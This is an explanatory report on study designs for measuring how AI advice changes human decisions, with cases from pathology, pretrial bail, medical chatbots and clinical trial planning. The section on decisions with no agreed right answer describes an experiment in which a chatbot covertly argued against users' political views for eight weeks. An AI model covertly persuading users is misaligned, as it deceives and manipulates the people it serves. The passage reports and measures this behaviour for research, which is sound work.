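The most direct method is to have each person answer first, then show the AI's advice and record the final answer. *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) used this method with five junior hormone specialists and 82 difficult cases. After reading advice from an AI called PULSE, each specialist corrected between 35% and 47% of their wrong first diagnoses, but the specialists also sometimes adopted wrong suggestions. Some of the corrections may have come from thinking about the case again, as with the second look in studies of CAD.

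Asking for a first answer can change what people do. Someone who has committed to a diagnosis may defend it, which would reduce both corrected and introduced errors. Having to write an answer down may make people think harder than usual, though they may think less if they expect help. The FDA's suggestion of randomly withholding the second look addresses only this last problem. A team can measure the total effect of asking by giving everyone the AI but asking only a random half for a first answer. If both halves end up equally accurate, the table of changed decisions probably also describes people who go straight to the AI.

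Another method is to have people judge the same cases in two separate sessions, as in the lung-pathology study. This avoids the commitment problem, but people sometimes answer the same case differently the second time. If 50 of the 1,000 answers would change between sessions anyway, half of them from right to wrong, about 25 of the errors counted as introduced by the AI would have nothing to do with it. A third, unaided session would show how many changes to expect without the AI.

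A randomized trial with separate groups avoids both problems, but it doesn't show what the same person would have decided without the AI. Accuracies of 70% without the AI and 71.5% with it are consistent with anywhere from 0 to 285 introduced errors per 1,000 decisions. If researchers also run the AI in the comparison group without showing its output, as the Spanish team did in its simulated consultations, they can compare the groups separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

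| AI's advice | Share of cases | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 80% | 76.3% | 83.8% | +7.5 points |
| Wrong | 20% | 45.0% | 22.5% | −22.5 points |
| All cases | 100% | 70.0% | 71.5% | +1.5 points |

Multiplying each difference by its share of cases gives +6.0 and −4.5 points, which match the 60 corrected and 45 introduced errors. The match is exact only if seeing the advice never leads anyone to move away from the advised answer. When the AI is rarely wrong, the second row is based on very few cases, so some teams deliberately include AI errors in simulations.

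### Pathologists and the 25% threshold

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) counted the decisions that pathology professionals changed when they saw an AI's estimate. The 28 participants, most with more than 15 years' experience, estimated what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The participants estimated all 20 images unaided and, two weeks later, did so again with the AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was inaccurate on about half of the images without any planted errors, partly because some images came from collections it had not trained on.

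The team counted an estimate as right if it fell on the same side of the 25% threshold as the reference standard, because one kind of DNA sequencing needs at least 25%. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the participant switched sides to match the AI. Twenty-nine of these switches corrected an error and 38 introduced one.

Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 introduced errors as 7% of all 560 assisted estimates, including those where the participant had been wrong at first and those where the AI was right. The share of correct judgements that wrong advice overturned must therefore be higher. In the invented example, the 45 introduced errors are 4.5% of all decisions, 6.4% of those the doctors got right alone, and 50% of those where the doctors were right and the AI was wrong. Only the last figure measures how well people resist bad advice. Introduced errors may be a small share of all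 decisions simply because the AI was seldom wrong.

The switches left the participants with 9 more errors, a loss of 1.6 percentage points, yet their estimates became more accurate on average. The mean distance from the reference fell from about 14.4 percentage points to 12.0. This can happen because an estimate can move closer to the truth and still land on the wrong side of the threshold. If the true share is 26%, changing an estimate from 30% to 24% halves the error but makes the sample look unsuitable for sequencing. Whether the AI helped depends on whether the laboratory uses the estimate itself or only which side of 25% it falls on.

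Neither result is strong evidence about the AI. Everyone worked unaided first, so practice may explain part of the improvement in the average. Some of the 38 switches would probably have happened without the AI, especially on images close to the threshold. Participants also made half of their estimates under a 10-second countdown. There were 19 introduced errors with the countdown and 19 without it, but those made with it were off by 27.8 points on average, compared with 19.4 without it. With so few errors, that difference could easily be chance.

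### When outcomes appear only for some decisions

The table of changed decisions requires a known right answer for every case, but in some kinds of work the decision determines whether anyone learns that answer. A judge who releases a suspect before trial will find out whether that person commits a new crime, but if the judge demands a cash deposit that the suspect cannot pay, nobody learns what would have happened after release. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It also occurs in medicine, where nobody can see whether a patient admitted to hospital with chest pain would have been safe at home.

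*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) develops a way to compare a person alone, a person with an AI and the AI alone despite this problem. It tests the method on a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020). The trial studied the Public Safety Assessment, a simple scoring formula that uses a suspect's age and criminal history to predict missed court dates and new crimes. Further rules turn the scores into a recommendation for cash bail or release on a signed promise to return. Court staff calculated the scores for every case but gave them to the judge only when the case number was even.

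The first data cover 1,891 people. The table uses Imai's counts for new crimes.

| | Judge without the advice | Judge with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Released on a promise, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Released on a promise, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

The judge can make two kinds of error. One is to release somebody who then commits a crime, which happened in 22.4% of cases without the advice and 21.3% with it. The other is to demand bail from somebody who would not have committed a crime if released. The last row includes these people but doesn't separate them from the others.

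Nobody can count the unnecessary bail decisions, but randomization lets us estimate how much the advice changed their number. Case numbers decided who was in which group, so about the same share of each group would have stayed out of trouble if released. Suppose that share is 70%. Without the advice, the judge released 52.4% who stayed out of trouble, so the other 17.6% must have got unnecessary bail. With the advice, the judge released 53.1% who stayed out of trouble, which leaves 16.9%. The advice therefore reduced unnecessary bail by 0.7 points. If the true share is 65%, the figures are 12.6% and 11.9%, and the difference is still 0.7 points because the unknown share cancels out. The unknown number of cancers cancels out in a similar way in the relative sensitivity of two screening methods.

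Adding the two changes gives about 1.7 fewer errors per 100 cases with the advice. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 9 fewer to 6 more, so the result is compatible with a useful benefit, no effect or some harm. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who used slightly updated data and adjusted for case characteristics, also found no significant difference.

By Ben-Michael and colleagues' counts, the judge made the recommended decision in 69.9% of cases without seeing the recommendation and in 75.5% after seeing it. So the recommendation changed at least one decision in 18, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

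#### Estimating how the algorithm would do alone

The trial had no group in which the algorithm made the decision, but staff had its recommendation for every case. Researchers can therefore look at the cases where a judge who had not seen the recommendation disagreed with it. In 195 cases the algorithm would have demanded bail but the judge released the person, so the outcome is known. The outcome is unknown in the 89 cases where the judge demanded bail from someone the algorithm would have released.

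Suppose 55 of the 195 released people committed a new crime. The algorithm would have been right about those 55 and wrong about the other 140, so it would have made 85 more errors than the judge in this group. If all 89 people in the unknown group would have committed a crime on release, the algorithm would have made 89 more errors than the judge there too. If none would have, it would have made 89 fewer. Across all 943 cases, the algorithm alone would therefore make between 4 fewer and 174 more errors than the judge. The range is narrower when the judge and algorithm disagree less often, and data from the group that saw the advice can narrow it further.

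Using the real outcomes, Ben-Michael's team found that the algorithm alone would have imposed substantially more unnecessary bail than the judge. The judge was clearly better if one unnecessary bail decision is at least 1.78 times as bad as one new crime by a released person. At lower ratios it was unclear which was better, and the algorithm was not clearly better at any ratio the team tried. The team got a similar result when Llama 3, a language model from 2024, made the decisions from the same information. Neither result is surprising, because the judge also had a police account of the arrest and sometimes heard about the suspect's job and family.

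#### What the method assumes

The method requires that the advice affect what suspects do only through the choice between bail and release. The judge could also order monitoring or drug tests, which the analysis leaves out. If the advice led the judge to order monitoring for some of those released, fewer of them might commit crimes, and in the analysis this would look like better decisions about whom to release.

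It also judges each decision only by what would happen after release. Of the 481 people given cash bail in Imai's data, 110 (23%) committed a new crime, since some people pay and go free. Demanding bail from somebody who would commit a crime either way counts as a correct decision, even though it doesn't prevent the crime. Imai and colleagues instead divide people into those who would not commit a crime either way, those whom bail would stop from committing one, and those who would commit one even if given bail. That is closer to what a court wants to know, but it takes stronger assumptions because nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. Their analysis suggested that the advice made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high risk scores. An average effect near zero would not show this difference. The same research group has since run a trial of the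 assessment in Utah, and *Triage Score* (2026) uses it to develop ways of improving the scores.

One judge switched between cases with and without the advice. Wang and Baiocchi point out that neither method allows for habituation. Imai's team tested whether earlier cases influenced later ones and found no sign of it, but the test may have been too weak to detect it.

### The public and medical chatbots

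An X-ray tool analyzes the same image the radiologist sees, but a chatbot depends on what the user tells it. It can therefore be right when researchers test it and wrong when a user consults it.

Bean, Payne and colleagues measured this gap in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common problems, such as a persistent headache, and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The team then randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to use either one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and health websites. Each person handled up to two scenarios and said what care they needed and which conditions they had considered.

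| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the chatbots | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Simulated users using the chatbots | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People with a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as the comparison group, but they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The comparison group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). Because the comparison group could search the internet, this does not show that chatbots made people worse than they would be with no help.

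Transcripts show that the chatbots lost their advantage in conversation with users. They mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of conversations, depending on the model, even though they named one about 95% of the time when given the whole scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations the team read closely, the user's first message left out important information, and users supplied more later in only 7 of these. The chatbots also made mistakes. When two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

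Users named a relevant condition in their final answers at most about half as often as the chatbots had mentioned one. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Users listed an average of 1.3, of which 39% were relevant, so they were hardly better than chance at picking the relevant suggestions.

So when researchers use the table of corrected and introduced errors for general assistants, they should judge whether the AI was right by what it told each user. If they used its score on the complete scenario, they would count it as right in 95% of cases and blame almost every failure on the user. Going by the transcripts, roughly 26 points of the 60-point gap between the chatbots' score and the users' arose before the user had received any good advice, and 34 arose afterwards. A chatbot that asks better questions might close the first part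 of the gap, and one that gives a single clear recommendation might close some of the second.

Bean's team did not ask participants for an answer before they used the chatbot, so the study can measure the net effect but not how many people the chatbots led away from a correct idea. The participants were also imagining the illness, and someone in real pain may describe it more fully. The team collected the data between August and October 2024, and today's models are far more capable, so the percentages may be out of date.

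#### Simulated users

Testing with real people is slow, so developers often have one language model play the user while another gives advice. Bean's team repeated the experiment with GPT-4o as the patient. The simulated users did much better than the real ones, as the table shows. They were also much too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either all ten simulated users chose the right level of care or none did.

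The simulation gave developers little help in finding the scenarios where people struggle, which it could have done even if its scores were always too high. Its scores were only weakly related to real users' scores for the level of care, and unrelated to them for naming conditions. One likely reason is that the simulated patient had the whole scenario in its prompt and passed on the relevant details more reliably than people do. Medical exam questions predicted real users' results no better. In several cases a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right. Better simulations may exist now, but a developer would have to check them against real users before relying on them.

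### Decisions with no agreed right answer

People also ask assistants which job to take or what to think about a tax. Nobody can mark these answers right or wrong, so researchers can't count the errors an assistant corrects or introduces. They can still measure whether it changed somebody's mind.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) describes an experiment with 3,160 participants. Over eight weeks, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people.

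The 21 points show how much a chatbot can change opinion when the whole purpose of the conversation is to persuade. The 1 point shows how much opinion changed when the subject came up only if people happened to ask about it among other things. The 1 point is the better guide to the effect of a biased assistant in ordinary use, just as a trial in a clinic is a better guide than a reader study, but it may not apply to subjects that users raise more often, or to people who rely on an assistant for years. A small average effect can also matter when an assistant has many users. If 1 point means that one person in a hundred changes sides, an assistant with a million users would change 10,000 minds.

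Averages can also hide this kind of influence. Suppose 500 people support a policy with a score of 70 out of 100, and 500 oppose it with a score of 30. A chatbot that argues against each person's view moves everyone 10 points towards the other side. The average score is still 50, although everyone's opinion has changed. Researchers therefore have to measure how far each person moved towards or away from the position their assistant took, and compare this with a group whose assistant took no position.

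#### Measures that replace accuracy

| Measure | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Movement towards the assistant's position, compared with a control group | How much the assistant changed views | Does not show whether the change was good |
| Agreement with the advice when people see it and when they do not | How many decisions the advice moved, as with the judge | Misses people who move in opposite directions |
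| Weight of advice | How far each person moved towards the advice | Works only for answers on a scale |
| Accuracy of the beliefs behind the decision | Whether people became better informed | Covers only the facts, not the values |
| People's own verdict once they know what the assistant was doing | Whether they accept the change | People may defend a view because they now hold it |

The weight of advice is the change in a person's answer divided by the distance between the first answer and the advice:

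(final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If somebody first says 20, the assistant says 40 and the person settles on 30, the weight given to the advice is 10/20, or 0.5. Ignoring the advice scores 0 and copying it scores 1. The formula is undefined when the first answer equals the advice, and it becomes erratic when the two are close. Rosbach and colleagues used a related measure that always lies between 0 and 1. Their pathologists averaged 0.51, rising from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. They cite earlier research in which people moved only about 30% of the way towards outside advice.

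In pathology, a weight of 0.5 would be too low for an excellent AI and too high for a poor one. For a political opinion, there is no accuracy figure to judge the weight by. The measure can also be above zero when the advice had no influence. Somebody whose first answer was unusually low by chance will tend to give a higher one next time, which looks like following the advice if the advice was higher too. A control group that answers twice without seeing the advice shows how much of this to expect.

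The last two rows of the table come closest to showing whether an influence was good. Most policy questions include some factual ones, such as how much a tax would raise, and researchers can check whether people's answers to those became more accurate. If an assistant shifts people's opinions and leaves them with more false beliefs, there is a strong case that its influence was bad. If people are better informed and still hold the new view after learning that the assistant was arguing for one side, the case is much weaker, though some would still object to the secrecy.

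#### Lessons that do not carry over

A panel of experts cannot supply a reference standard for these decisions. Pathologists' agreement on a diagnosis is evidence about the patient, but economists' agreement on which tax they prefer partly reflects their values.

Over-reliance also loses its usual meaning, because it refers to following wrong advice. Instead of planting errors, researchers can randomly assign some people to an assistant that argues for a policy and others to one that argues against it, keeping everything else the same. Nobody has to decide which side is right. If both assistants are equally persuasive, half the difference between the groups' average final opinions is the average influence of one assistant.

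Testing the same person with and without the AI works badly for opinions, because people remember their earlier answers and may want to appear consistent. An argument from one conversation also influences them in the next, so researchers should randomize people rather than conversations. Comparing different people takes a much larger sample. If opinion on a yes-or-no question is evenly divided, a trial would need about 39,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a change of 1 percentage point. Asking for views on a finer scale, both before and after the conversation, reduces that number considerably.

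The rules about margins for accuracy also apply to influence. A company that wants to show that its assistant does not sway users politically needs an equivalence test, with a margin of, say, 2 points in either direction.

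## Choosing a design and putting studies in order

No single design answers every question about an AI assistant. The table compares the four families.

| | Reader study | Simulation-based trial | Randomized trial in routine care | Stepped-wedge trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows that the AI caused the change | Yes, if the order of readings is balanced | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the analysis allows for the calendar month |
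| Realism | Low, since no patient depends on the answer | Low, though clinicians may have to take a history | High | High |
| Measures accuracy | Very well, because researchers know the answer for each case | Well, but on few cases | Less well, because some missed patients never come to light | Less well, for the same reason |
| Finds rare harms | No | Only how clinicians respond to planted errors | Only the less rare ones | Only the less rare ones |
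| Shows change over months of use | No | No | Yes, if clinicians or sites stay in one group | Partly, since no unaided sites remain at the end |
| Cost and speed | Cheap, takes months | Cheap, takes months | Expensive, often takes years | Cheaper if a rollout is happening anyway, but needs many patients |

Even large trials can miss rare harms. If a harm doesn't occur in any of *n* patients, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. A trial with 18,000 patients in the AI group and no cases of a particular harm therefore can't rule out a rate of 1 in 6,000. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy* reviews AI that helps surgeons avoid cutting the bile duct, a rare but serious injury. It warns that better recognition of anatomy doesn't prove there are fewer injuries, which will probably take multicentre comparisons and long surveillance to show.

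### One imagined tool in all four designs

For example, a developer might want to test an AI that marks signs of pneumonia on chest X-rays in emergency departments, where 5% of the patients X-rayed have pneumonia. Without the AI, clinicians find 80% of these cases, and the developer expects them to find 85% with it.

| Design | Size needed for an 80% chance of detecting the gain |
|---|---|
| Trial that randomizes patients | 36,000 patients |
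| Reader study | 10 readers and 320 stored X-rays, each read twice |
| Simulation-based trial | 260 clinicians with 20 cases each |
| Stepped-wedge trial | 12 hospitals, 7 months and 100,000 patients |

The formula used earlier for screening trials gives the first figure, 7.85 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.85 × 0.15) ÷ 0.05², or about 900 ill patients per group. At 5% prevalence, each group needs 18,000 patients. About 34,000 of the 36,000 patients in the two groups are healthy and help only to measure false alarms.

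A reader study needs far fewer cases because it can use stored X-rays from ill patients and compare each reader's results with and without AI. Suppose that in every 100 ill patients, the AI leads a reader to correct 9 misses and drop 4 correct findings. One reader would then need about 400 ill cases. Ten readers who each read every case would need about 160, assuming that their true gains have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points and that two readers' changes on the same case have a correlation of 0.2. If 160 healthy cases are added and each reader reads every case with and without AI, the study needs 6,400 readings.

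In a laboratory study, the team gives up the normal mix of patients and any real consequences. *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography* shows how much this can matter. With no limit on recalls, its five readers recalled between 18.5% and 34.0% of women in the laboratory, compared with about 10% at a first screening in Australian practice.

A simulation-based trial also avoids recruiting thousands of healthy patients, but if it randomizes clinicians, it still needs 900 answers about ill patients in each group before adjusting for clustering. With 10 ill cases per clinician and an intracluster correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1.45, which raises the requirement to about 1,300 answers from 130 clinicians in each group. Many published simulations have had 50 to 80 clinicians in total, too few to detect a 5-point gain.

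Simulations are better suited to measuring how clinicians respond to wrong advice, where the effects are larger. If wrong advice lowers accuracy from 70% to 50%, about 40 clinicians, each given six cases with wrong advice, would be enough to detect the drop, but the result would apply mainly to those six cases. *Effect of deep learning-based assistive technology use on chest radiograph interpretation* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2021) reports a simulation-based study of a similar tool with emergency physicians.

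Suppose two of the 12 hospitals in the stepped wedge switch to the AI each month after the first, and the intracluster correlation is 0.01. The trial then needs about 60 ill patients per hospital per month, or 5,000 overall, according to the Hussey and Hughes formula. That is nearly three times as many as the trial that randomizes patients needs. The calculation assumes that the AI's effect stays constant.

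If researchers instead gave the AI to six of these hospitals and compared them with the other six, without measuring accuracy beforehand, no number of patients would be enough to detect a 5-point gain with 80% power. That requires a standard error of about 1.8 points, and differences between hospitals alone would give one of 2.2 points. The team should therefore randomize patients unless clinicians are likely to apply what they learn from the AI to unassisted cases.

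### A sensible order, with reasons to stop

Cheap studies should come first when they can rule a tool out. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends testing on old data first, followed by a silent run, early studies with clinicians, a randomized trial, and surveillance after deployment. A large training set doesn't justify skipping steps. *From scanner to scalpel* points out that an algorithm may have learned from millions of past records and still have no evidence from live use.

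#### Running the AI silently

In a silent trial, the AI analyses data from new patients in the clinic where it would be used, but nobody treating them sees its output. This tests the software on local patients and equipment. Sarah Eskreis-Winkler and colleagues in New York found that approved tools can do worse in the clinic than in published research, especially at centres that see many women who have had breast-conserving treatment (AuntMinnie, *AI's performance in clinical settings may differ from literature*, 2025).

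In the pneumonia example, about 500 of 10,000 patients would have pneumonia, and clinicians would find 400 of them without AI. Raising sensitivity to 85% means finding 425. If the AI flags fewer than 25 of the patients whom clinicians missed, the team should stop, because the tool could not produce the expected gain even if clinicians accepted every useful flag and still found the original 400. If they accept only half of the useful flags, the AI has to flag at least 50 of the missed patients.

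An expert panel can check this by reviewing only the X-rays that the AI flagged and the clinicians cleared. There would be about 500 of these if the AI wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients. Before starting, the team has to decide who will act if the panel finds a patient who still needs treatment.

Silent trials have the usual problems with reference standards. *The silent trial* describes a test of AI for kidney ultrasounds that counted patients as having a blockage if they had surgery, but the decision to operate also depends on patients' preferences and surgeons' judgement. There is little agreement on how to run silent trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a global review found huge variations in their methods and measures. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends that teams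 document stress tests, such as tests on images distorted by metal implants, before going further.

#### A reader study or a simulation

The next stage tests what clinicians do with the output. A reader study suits the pneumonia tool because the X-ray contains most of the relevant information. If the AI is rarely wrong, a small simulation with planted errors can supplement the reader study.

The reader study above would estimate the gain to within about 3.5 points either way. If readers gained 1 point, the 95% confidence interval would run from −2.5 to +4.5. That would rule out the expected 5-point gain, and the developer should stop or redesign the tool. The developer should do the same if readers accept so much wrong advice that the gain disappears once the team reweights the results to match the tool's error rate in the silent run.

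#### A small live pilot

A one-month pilot at one hospital would cover about 1,200 patients, 60 of them ill. The confidence interval for sensitivity would extend about 9 percentage points either way, so the pilot can't show whether accuracy improved, and the team shouldn't use its accuracy results to decide whether to continue. The pilot can show whether the marks arrive before the clinician decides, how often clinicians override them, and what happens when the software fails. The team should stop if the marks usually arrive too late, if clinicians stop opening them, or if a failure puts a patient at risk that staff would not have noticed.

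#### A randomized trial

The trial with 36,000 patients then tests whether the gain holds in practice. Raising sensitivity from 80% to 85% would find 2.5 more ill patients per 1,000 patients tested. Each percentage point of lost specificity would add 9.5 false alarms per 1,000, or about 4 for each extra ill patient found. The developer should stop if the confidence interval excludes a worthwhile gain, or if the false alarms outweigh the gain. An independent committee should be able to end the trial early if patients in the AI group are coming to harm. If a health service has already committed to the tool, randomizing the order in which hospitals get it can replace this stage.

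#### Monitoring

After deployment, accuracy can fall because the patients, the equipment or the clinicians' habits change. If the team compares sensitivity with a fixed target of 85%, it needs definitive diagnoses for about 430 ill patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 80%. One hospital would take seven months to collect them, while 12 hospitals together would take less than three weeks. Counting how often clinicians agree with the AI is quicker, but, as in the pulmonary embolism rollout, it cannot show whether clinicians are judging better or checking less.

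The hospital should decide in advance what result would make it switch the AI off. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found limited direct evidence on how organizations monitor, adapt and retire AI models in routine practice. After a substantial update, the software should go back to the silent stage.

Some developers have followed part of this sequence. In *A deep learning model for intracranial aneurysm detection* (2024), a Chinese team trained an AI on 16,546 scans to find bulging arteries in the brain. The team tested it on 900 cases that had a definitive X-ray of the blood vessels, studied how it affected clinicians' accuracy, and then tried it in real practice, recruiting 120 clinicians from 15 hospitals. *Assessing the Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection*, by Shi, Hu and colleagues, is the published plan for a multicentre randomized trial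 of AI for the same task, which will also follow patients' outcomes.

### How well early results predict later ones

The case for this order depends on a poor early result predicting a poor later one, and there is little evidence that it does. No review seems to have compared, for a set of AI tools, each tool's gain in a reader study with its gain in live use.

*Impact of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2026) pooled the results of randomized trials, but only five met its criteria. AI assistance raised accuracy by 0.18 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.362). The likely range for the effect in a new setting was much wider, from −0.24 to 0.60, and the gain was no longer statistically significant without the most favourable study.

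The count of five depends on narrow criteria. Wang and Baiocchi's review included 149 medical trials of algorithm-assisted decisions from a period of about three and a half years. *Meta-Analysis Examines Impact of AI in Radiology for Cancer Detection* (Hall, 2025) covers 49 randomized trials in cancer detection alone.

But at least three of the five studies do not seem to be trials in routine care at all:

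- The most favourable study, which the review describes as a trial with 660 participants, is by Homayounieh, Digumarthy and colleagues (2021), *An Artificial Intelligence-Based Chest X-ray Model on Human Nodule Detection Accuracy*. Nine radiologists read 100 stored X-rays with and without AI, and their accuracy rose by 6.4 percentage points.
- The review describes a study by Yun as a trial of chest X-rays in 7,200 patients. Yun, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Deep learning based automatic detection algorithm for acute intracranial haemorrhage*, in fact had nine doctors read stored brain scans from 296 patients.
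- The third is a simulation by Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021), *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*. It had 22 physicians, not the 58 in the review. They were right in 57.4% of cases with the AI's list of diagnoses and 56.3% without it. This is the Japanese trial mentioned earlier, in which half of the lists lacked the correct diagnosis, so the average says little about the AI's effect in a clinic.

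These three studies account for 7,918 of the review's 12,657 participants. The pooled figure therefore mixes early and late designs and cannot show whether results from one predict results from the other.

The other two were live trials by overlapping teams in South Korea, with different results. *AI Improves Nodule Detection on Chest Radiographs in a Health Screening Population* (Nam, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) found a benefit, as Homayounieh's reader study would suggest. *Conventional Versus Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Interpretation of Chest Radiographs* (Hwang, Goo and colleagues, 2023) tested AI on emergency patients with breathing problems, and the review puts its effect at 0.011 standard deviations, almost zero. Yet Hwang's team had earlier analyzed more than 1,000 stored X-rays from the emergency department and found that AI could make trainee radiologists more sensitive (Ridley,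 *AI may help improve sensitivity of ED chest x-ray reads*).

Other cases also suggest caution. CAD looked better in early studies than in later clinical use, and the Kenyan assistant reduced errors in clinicians' notes without a detectable effect on treatment failure. In the trials Hall describes, AI raised adenoma detection by 22% but had no significant effect on the detection of advanced adenomas.

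A good live result may not transfer to another setting either. MASAI found more cancers with Transpara in a Swedish programme where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study* describes an American study of the same software in which one radiologist read each mammogram. The study compared examinations from 2024 and 2025 with those from the previous two years, 24,520 in all, and found no significant benefit. Because this was a before-and-after comparison, the difference between the countries may not be real.

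These cases are too few, and too likely to have been noticed because they were surprising, to show reliably how much to reduce the gain from a reader study when planning a trial. A cautious team could plan for half the gain. For the pneumonia tool, detecting a rise from 80% to 82.5% would take about 153,000 patients instead of 36,000, so the size of the reduction can decide whether a trial is affordable.

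### Faults that show in a published study

Readers can find many of a study's weaknesses in its paper. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 131 studies of 36 commercial AI products that analyse images of the eye. Only 38% of the studies were independent of the manufacturer, 27% reported the model version, and 22% had a sample-size calculation. In 22% of the studies, the AI was compared with humans without any other reference standard.

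The study by Yun and colleagues shows why a title isn't enough to judge a study. Its title includes the phrase "pivotal randomized clinical trial", but about half of its patients had a brain bleed, and the main analysis treated 2,664 readings by nine doctors as independent. A second analysis that accounted for correlation among the readings still found a gain in accuracy, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.0075 instead of below 0.0001).

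| Fault | Visible sign |
|---|---|
| A reader study presented as a clinical trial | "Randomized" in the title, but stored cases and a washout in the methods |
| Related answers counted as independent | A few readers, thousands of readings, a chi-square test and a very narrow confidence interval |
| No unaided group at the same time | Columns headed "before" and "after", or groups from different years |
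| Readier alarms passed off as better judgement | A gain in sensitivity, with specificity or recalls missing from the abstract |
| A reference standard that the AI could influence | "Agreement" in place of accuracy, or a panel that saw the AI's output |
| A main outcome chosen after the results | A different main outcome in the trial's registration, or a registration date after the study ended |
| A small study read as proof of no effect | "No significant difference" beside an interval that includes a worthwhile gain or loss |
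| A non-inferiority margin that is too loose | No reason given for the margin, or a margin as large as the comparison method's known advantage |
| An AI tested on familiar data | Test cases from the same hospitals or collection as the training cases |
| An exaggerated gain on hard cases | "Hard" defined by the mistakes of the study's own unaided readers |
| An unrealistic number of AI errors | No figure for the AI's standalone accuracy on the study's cases |
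| A pooled result built on misdescribed studies | Participant numbers or designs that differ from those in the original papers |
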